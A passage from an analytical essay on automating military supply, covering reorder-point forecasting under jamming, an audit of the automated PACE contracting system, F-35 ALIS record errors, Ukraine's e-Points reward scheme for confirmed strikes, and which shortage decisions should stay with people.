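reorder point = 30 × 4 + 1.65 × 10 × √4 = 120 + 33 = 153

If the program reorders when stock falls to 153 batteries, the battalion will have enough to last until resupply 95 per cent of the time. The program can calculate the reorder point, but someone has to choose the level of protection. Choosing 99 per cent would raise the reorder point to 167. The 14 extra batteries would cut the risk of running out during a wait from one in 20 to one in 100, but no other battalion could use them in the meantime. If the 95 per cent is a factory setting, the supplier has made that choice for the army.

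The formula also assumes that every delivery takes exactly four days. If the delivery time has a standard deviation of one day, the reserve rises from 33 batteries to about 60 and the reorder point to 180. An enemy who shells the supply road can therefore make the calculation less accurate than a few busy nights would. A long battle would also make it less accurate, because heavy days would follow one another instead of being offset by light ones.

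### When jammed units stop reporting

The rule fails badly if the program treats a missing report as a report of zero. Suppose the battalion has 200 batteries and three companies that each use ten a day. The program tracks the stock by subtracting what the companies report using, without counting the batteries on the shelf. Then the enemy jams two of the companies, and their reports stop.

The recorded stock now falls by ten a day while the real stock falls by 30. The recorded stock reaches 153 on the fifth day, and the program places an order that arrives on the ninth, two days after the real stock runs out. With accurate reports, the program would have ordered on the second day, and the delivery would have arrived with 33 batteries left.

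A program that also updates its forecast does worse. It estimates demand at ten a day, with a standard deviation of about 6, and lowers the reorder point to 59. The recorded stock doesn't fall that far until the fifteenth day, more than a week after the battalion ran out. The orchestrator takes its battery forecast from the same program, so nothing prompts it to save power.

When a company stops reporting, a better program would record "unknown" instead of zero. It could keep using the last confirmed rate and alert a logistics officer after, say, 12 hours of silence. The officer could try another radio or ask the last driver who went there. The software can't determine whether a silent company is fighting hard under jamming, has withdrawn or has been destroyed, and each case calls for a different delivery.

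Armies also forecast badly even without jamming. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOD IG Report Calls for In-Depth Review of Military Services’ Spare Parts*, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the US Army overstated its spare-parts forecasts by more than $200 million in fiscal year 2021. The Army also ordered $148 million of parts it had not forecast. These errors don't cancel out, because a surplus of one part doesn't help a mechanic who needs another.

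### Purchase orders that no buyer saw

The most detailed public record of automated military buying is an audit, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Controls Governing the Procurement Automated Contract Evaluation System Need Improvement* (2012). It concerns the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which supplies US forces with nearly all their consumable items and 84 per cent of their spare parts. In 2004 the agency introduced a program called PACE for purchases of up to $100,000, partly to free its limited staff for more complicated contracts.

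Suppliers sent quotes online. PACE could award a purchase of up to $3,000 once the request had been open for three days, and usually waited 14 days for larger ones. If a quote failed one of its checks, often the price check, PACE passed it to a human buyer. According to an agency guide, a "successful PACE item is never viewed by a buyer". In fiscal years 2008 to 2010, PACE awarded 538,574 contracts, and 333,304 of them, worth about $1.5 billion, involved no manual step.

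Those contracts still carried contracting officers' signatures. The officers had agreed once to let the program use their signatures, and after that it did so without notifying them before or afterward. The inspector general concluded that this broke two federal laws, because nobody can intend to sign a document they haven't seen. The inspector general asked the agency to stop and judged the agency's reply on that point unresponsive. A commander at the river who approves a strike on a blurred truck has at least seen the truck, but the contracting officers made no decision about the contracts they were recorded as approving.

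People didn't check the finished purchases very well either. One supply centre reviewed its most expensive small purchases each month, but its September 2010 review included no PACE awards. Another reviewed PACE awards but compared unit prices without allowing for quantity or date, and it could not show that it had corrected the overpricing it found.

The audit also looked at urgent orders for items the agency didn't stock. The agency kept the most urgent orders out of PACE but let the program handle 15,462 that were nearly as urgent. On average, these took 23 days to reach a contract and 75 to reach the unit. The audit warned that the delay could have affected missions, though these averages don't show how much faster a human buyer would have been.

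The agency could have had people approve every contract. The 333,304 contracts came to 444 a day over about 750 working days, and spending five minutes on each would have taken about five people. But five minutes is barely enough to read an order, and the smaller contracts averaged only $824. The 91,413 larger ones averaged about $14,400. Spending an hour on each, long enough to compare prices, would have taken about 15 people.

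The Defense Logistics Agency's *Defense Logistics Acquisition Directive* (2000), last revised in January 2026, has a programme of internal controls for automated buying that covers the pricing logic, the training of contracting officers, reviews of files after the award, and price trends. So people supervise the rules and inspect the results, which seems right for a box of bolts because the agency can recover from overpaying for one.

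### Aircraft that software grounded by mistake

Bad records can also stop a force that has everything it needs. ALIS, the original logistics system for the F-35 fighter, tracked parts, maintenance and supply. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that the system's electronic records of parts were often incorrect, corrupt or missing. ALIS would then signal that an aircraft should not fly, even when mechanics knew they had safely fitted the right part. Squadron leaders sometimes overrode the system and flew the aircraft, taking on the risk themselves.

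ALIS warned against flying when a record was missing, whereas the battery program in the example does nothing when a report is missing. Grounding the aircraft is the safer default, since a faulty part can kill the pilot. But if false warnings are common, staff get used to overriding them and may override a correct one. The squadron's mechanics could at least inspect the aircraft, while a clerk at a distant depot can't check how many batteries a company has left when its communications are jammed.

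The Pentagon announced ODIN, the successor to ALIS, in January 2020. ODIN began with smaller, faster servers running the existing ALIS software, and the planned quick replacement became a gradual transition. The faster servers save mechanics time but don't correct errors in parts records.

### Planning software and delivery robots

AI has since moved from ordering parts towards deciding who gets them. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit chose Scale AI to lead Thunderforge, a project to use AI agents in military planning, including allocating resources across a theatre of war. The Pentagon's Agent Network likewise offers commanders options, and a person still chooses among them. But an officer who receives a finished plan may not notice that one of its many rows takes the last batteries from the river battalion.

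Ukraine has gone furthest in automating the final stretch of the supply route, where drivers are most likely to die. *DELTA expands* (ArmyInform, 2026) reports that 82 units joined a scheme that rewards supply runs by ground robots in two weeks of December 2025. The authorities verified 4,300 runs in that time, an average of nearly four a day for each unit. Units had also carried out about 60 verified evacuations of wounded soldiers.

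These totals don't separate robots that steer themselves from robots that a soldier drives by video. Remote driving has been the norm in Ukraine, so a person usually still decides whether to turn back under fire or which wounded soldier to load, but does so from a shelter, over a link that the enemy can jam.

### Ukraine's points for equipment

Under Ukraine's "Army of Drones Bonus" programme, also called e-Points, units earn points for confirmed results and spend them on drones and other equipment, so a price list determines much of the allocation.

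Ukrainian drone crews earn points for a strike by uploading video of it to Delta, the battlefield software Ukraine also uses to coordinate its drone pilots. Each claim needs at least two videos, usually one from the attacking drone and one from a drone watching nearby, according to *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026), a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Specialists at Brave1, the government's defence-technology agency, check the evidence before the crew's unit receives its points. The unit then uses them to order from an online shop, and the state procurement agency has the manufacturer deliver directly to the unit.

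*What do front-line units pick most from Ukraine's unique 1,800-item weapons store?* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that the shop offers about 1,800 items and that units have ordered more than $2 billion of equipment there. Items in stock arrive in about eight days. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) reports that the shop had delivered more than 774,000 pieces of equipment by November 2026. Drones made 257,264 recorded hits in October, or about 8,300 a day.

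The full list of values is classified, so outsiders rely on what officials and soldiers disclose. Petrov quotes several from Brave1's director in *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement*. Others appear in The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* (2025) and NDTV's *Ukraine's "Call Of Duty" Style War System Rewards Troops For Russian Kills*, which cites The Times. The newest is in Бондаренко's *В пять раз больше мотивации* (2026), which covers a Cabinet decision about jet-powered attack drones.

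| Confirmed result | Latest public value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Killing an infantry soldier | 12 points | NDTV, May 2026 |
| Wounding one | 8 points; Brave1's director gives 12 for any casualty | NDTV; Petrov |
| Killing or wounding a drone pilot | Twice the infantry value, so about 24 | The Philadelphia Inquirer, May 2026 |
| Capturing a soldier | 120 points | The Guardian, November 2025 |
| Immobilising a tank | 20 points | Petrov |
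| Destroying a tank | 40 points | Petrov |
| Evacuating a wounded comrade by ground robot | 70 to 120 points, depending on difficulty | ArmyInform, January 2026 |
| Shooting down a jet-powered Geran-4 or Geran-5 drone | Five times the value of an ordinary Shahed | Бондаренко, December 2026 |

By November 2026, the National Guard's units had accumulated 1.7 million points, equal to $195 million, according to Укрінформ's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026). A point is therefore worth about $115. At that rate, killing an infantry soldier earns a unit nearly $1,400 of equipment, and evacuating a wounded comrade earns $8,000 to $14,000.

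The points scheme replaces a slow central process in which, according to CSIS's *How and Why Ukraine's Military Is Going Digital*, the ministry plans purchases a year ahead, units still request equipment by spreadsheet, and manufacturers almost never hear how their products performed. With points, a crew can buy the drone it knows how to fly, and manufacturers soon find out which models crews choose.

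### How the table steers supply and targets

Suppose a crew can use its 100 drones to make 40 confirmed infantry kills or to destroy ten tanks. At 40 points per tank, hunting tanks earns the crew 400 points. If an infantry soldier is worth 6 points, hunting infantry earns only 240, so the crew does better with tanks. If officials raise the infantry value to 12, hunting infantry earns 480. The Vampire, a heavy bomber drone, cost 43 points according to DroneXL (2025), so the crew can now buy 11 by hunting infantry or nine by hunting tanks. The new value gives the crew a reason to switch to infantry, although nobody has ordered it to change targets or approved any attack.

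Ukraine's drone bonus program at first gave units 3 points for an infantry soldier, and units went for armoured vehicles instead. Some crews chased vehicles while Russian infantry came dangerously close, according to *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified* (Shevko, 2025). Senior commanders argued about this at their monthly meetings, and the value of a soldier rose to 6 points and then 12. Shevko already reported a value of up to 12 in June 2025, but *Drone Bonus Program*, a government page by Digital State UA, dates the rise from 6 to 12 to September.

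Officials say drone units killed or wounded more than 18,000 Russian soldiers that September, twice as many as in October 2024. The Independent links the rise to the higher reward, but the comparison is weak evidence for that link. Brave1's director says Russia was by then pulling its vehicles back and sending small groups of infantry forward. Crews would have encountered more infantry regardless of the reward, which officials raised because of this change in Russian tactics.

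People who know the units give better evidence. *Ukraine's "e-Points" Are Steering Drone Teams Towards Higher Value Targets* (Low, 2026) reposts Business Insider interviews with two of them. An analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment said the points were "absolutely" changing which targets soldiers chose, and that this was the system's purpose. An expert at the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, said the points encouraged units to go after trucks and barracks more than 100 kilometres behind the front. Neither could say how much of the change came from the points and how much from better drones.

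The table also steers supply, since units that hit more targets get more supplies. Ukraine's then deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told the Guardian that this was becoming a "self-reinforcing cycle". According to Petrov, units earned 914,101 points in one month, and just two units earned 18 per cent of them. A drone pilot quoted by Shevko compared the scheme to football's Premier League, where a club that starts without money never catches up. Some units withheld intelligence from their neighbours, and others moved drones from quiet sectors to busy ones, where they could score points. A software developer objected that a quiet sector may come under attack the next month.

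The commander of another drone regiment blamed this on selfish commanders, who he said were a minority. He described how his regiment and a National Guard brigade destroyed three vehicles together, and each commander wanted the other to take the credit for a disputed one. That speaks well of both units, but the unit that gave up the credit also gave up drones. The influence of points is also limited. In mid-2025 many units got only about a fifth of their drones through points, and a commander told The Guardian that orders come before points.

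At the river, the scheme would add pressure to attack that would not be visible at any approval gate. An approved attack on an army truck would earn points, and therefore batteries, but the commander's refusal to attack the truck with eleven people in it would earn nothing. Over a few months, the careful battalion could end up with fewer drones even though no superior had penalised the refusal.

*Ready Soldier One*, published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, argues that the scheme helps units fight lawfully because they have to submit recorded evidence and buy vetted weapons through official channels instead of finding their own. The first point has some force, because a crew that knows a stranger will watch the video has a reason to be careful. But the check comes after the attack, so it can deny the crew points for hitting a farmer's truck but is too late to save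 the farmer.

Ukraine also uses the videos to train its recognition software. The training archive holds about five million labelled images, most of them from Delta, according to Averre. If crews film what earns points, the archive will probably fill up with high-scoring targets, and the software may be worse at recognising other targets.

Al-Majdalani (2026), in *Gamified War in Ukraine*, concludes that any change to the point values is a strategic decision that people should debate, not leave to "quiet tweaks in the code". He invokes Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Crews might send several drones at one tank to raise their score. Ukraine seems to treat the points table as seriously as he asks, at least in private. Commanders have argued over it, and the Cabinet amended the programme's rules to raise the reward for jet-powered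 drones. The public can't join the debate while the values are secret, but publishing them would show Russia which of its soldiers and weapons Ukraine most wants to hit.

### Good data and clear goals

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay explain why much of supply suits automation. They treat AI as an inexpensive way to make predictions. A prediction is useful only if it is based on good data and someone has judged what matters, and AI provides neither the data nor the judgment. An organisation can fully automate a task when the data are good and people agree on the goal; otherwise, people have to do more of the task themselves.

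Much routine supply meets both conditions. An army has years of records on how many filters a truck uses, and nobody disputes that the truck should have them. Goldfarb and Lindsay contrast such work with command in battle, where the data are patchy and commanders disagree about aims. They also expect opponents to attack the data, as jamming does with the battery forecast. By their argument, a task that suits automation in peacetime may no longer suit it once the enemy interferes.

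The argument applies less well to shortages. When there is enough for everyone, the goal is to meet each request at a reasonable cost. In a shortage, even perfect data may not settle who should go without.

### Sharing out a hundred batteries

Suppose the brigade's depot has 100 batteries left for the night. The river battalion asks for 60 and needs at least 50 to watch the crossing until four. A neighbouring battalion also asks for 60, and needs at least 50 for an attack at dawn. The robots that fetch the wounded need 30, ten for each of three soldiers. The requests total 150 and the minimum needs total 130, so the depot can't meet even the minimum needs.

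| Rule | River battalion | Attacking battalion | Evacuation robots | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets two thirds of their request | 40 | 40 | 20 | Two of the three wounded get out; neither battalion can do its job |
| Battalions first | 50 | 50 | 0 | The watch and the attack; no evacuation |
| Wounded first, then the river | 50 | 20 | 30 | The evacuation and the watch; no attack |
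| Most confirmed hits last month (here, the attacking battalion) first | 40 | 60 | 0 | The attack only |

The equal cut looks the fairest but achieves the least. A program set to complete as many tasks as possible could avoid it, but its choice would depend on how it counted tasks. If the whole evacuation counts as one task, evacuating the wounded and watching the river scores two, the same as watching the river and attacking. If each wounded soldier counts as a task, the evacuation option scores four and the other still scores two. A programmer might have chosen the counting method months earlier without thinking of it as a decision about wounded soldiers.

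The brigade commander can also look for options that aren't in the table, such as delaying the attack a day or sending a truck to fetch the wounded under cover of fog. The two battalion commanders can't settle who gets the batteries themselves, because each has a claim to them. A person won't necessarily choose better, since a tired colonel may favour whoever shouted loudest on the radio. But the colonel can ask what each unit would do with ten more batteries, and has to answer to the soldiers who went without.

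This doesn't require the colonel to approve every crate. A brigade can set priorities beforehand, such as "wounded first, then whoever is in contact with the enemy", and let software apply them through the night. These priorities work like the engagement limits in the river commander's plan and have the same weakness, since they cover only the shortages somebody foresaw. So the software also needs a threshold at which it must stop and refer the decision to a person, for instance when a delivery would leave any unit unable to carry out its orders.

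### Which supply decisions need a person

The table sorts the decisions by what a mistake would cost and whether anyone could undo it in time.

| Decision | What software can do alone | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering common items | Order at the set level | Choosing the level of protection; finding out why a unit has gone silent |
| Buying standard parts | Compare quotes and award small contracts | Checking the pricing rules and a sample of purchases; handling urgent orders |
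| Planning routes | Pick a road and a time | Accepting the danger to a driver, or to civilians along the road |
| Sharing out a shortage | Apply a priority order and work out what each option would leave possible | Setting the order; deciding when a unit would have to give up its mission |
| Evacuating the wounded | Find a free robot and a route | Deciding who goes first when there is room for only some |
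| Rewarding units for results | Add up the points | Setting and changing the values |

A person who makes one of these decisions also has to learn of the problem in time to act. The inspector general criticized PACE partly because contracting officers did not learn of purchases either before or after the program signed for them. The river commander would have the same problem if the depot cut the delivery from 60 batteries to 40 without notice. If told at ten in the evening, the commander could ask the brigade to reconsider, or give up the far bend of the river to save enough power for second looks at the ford. By three in the morning, when drones are already landing because they are low on charge, it is too late to do either.
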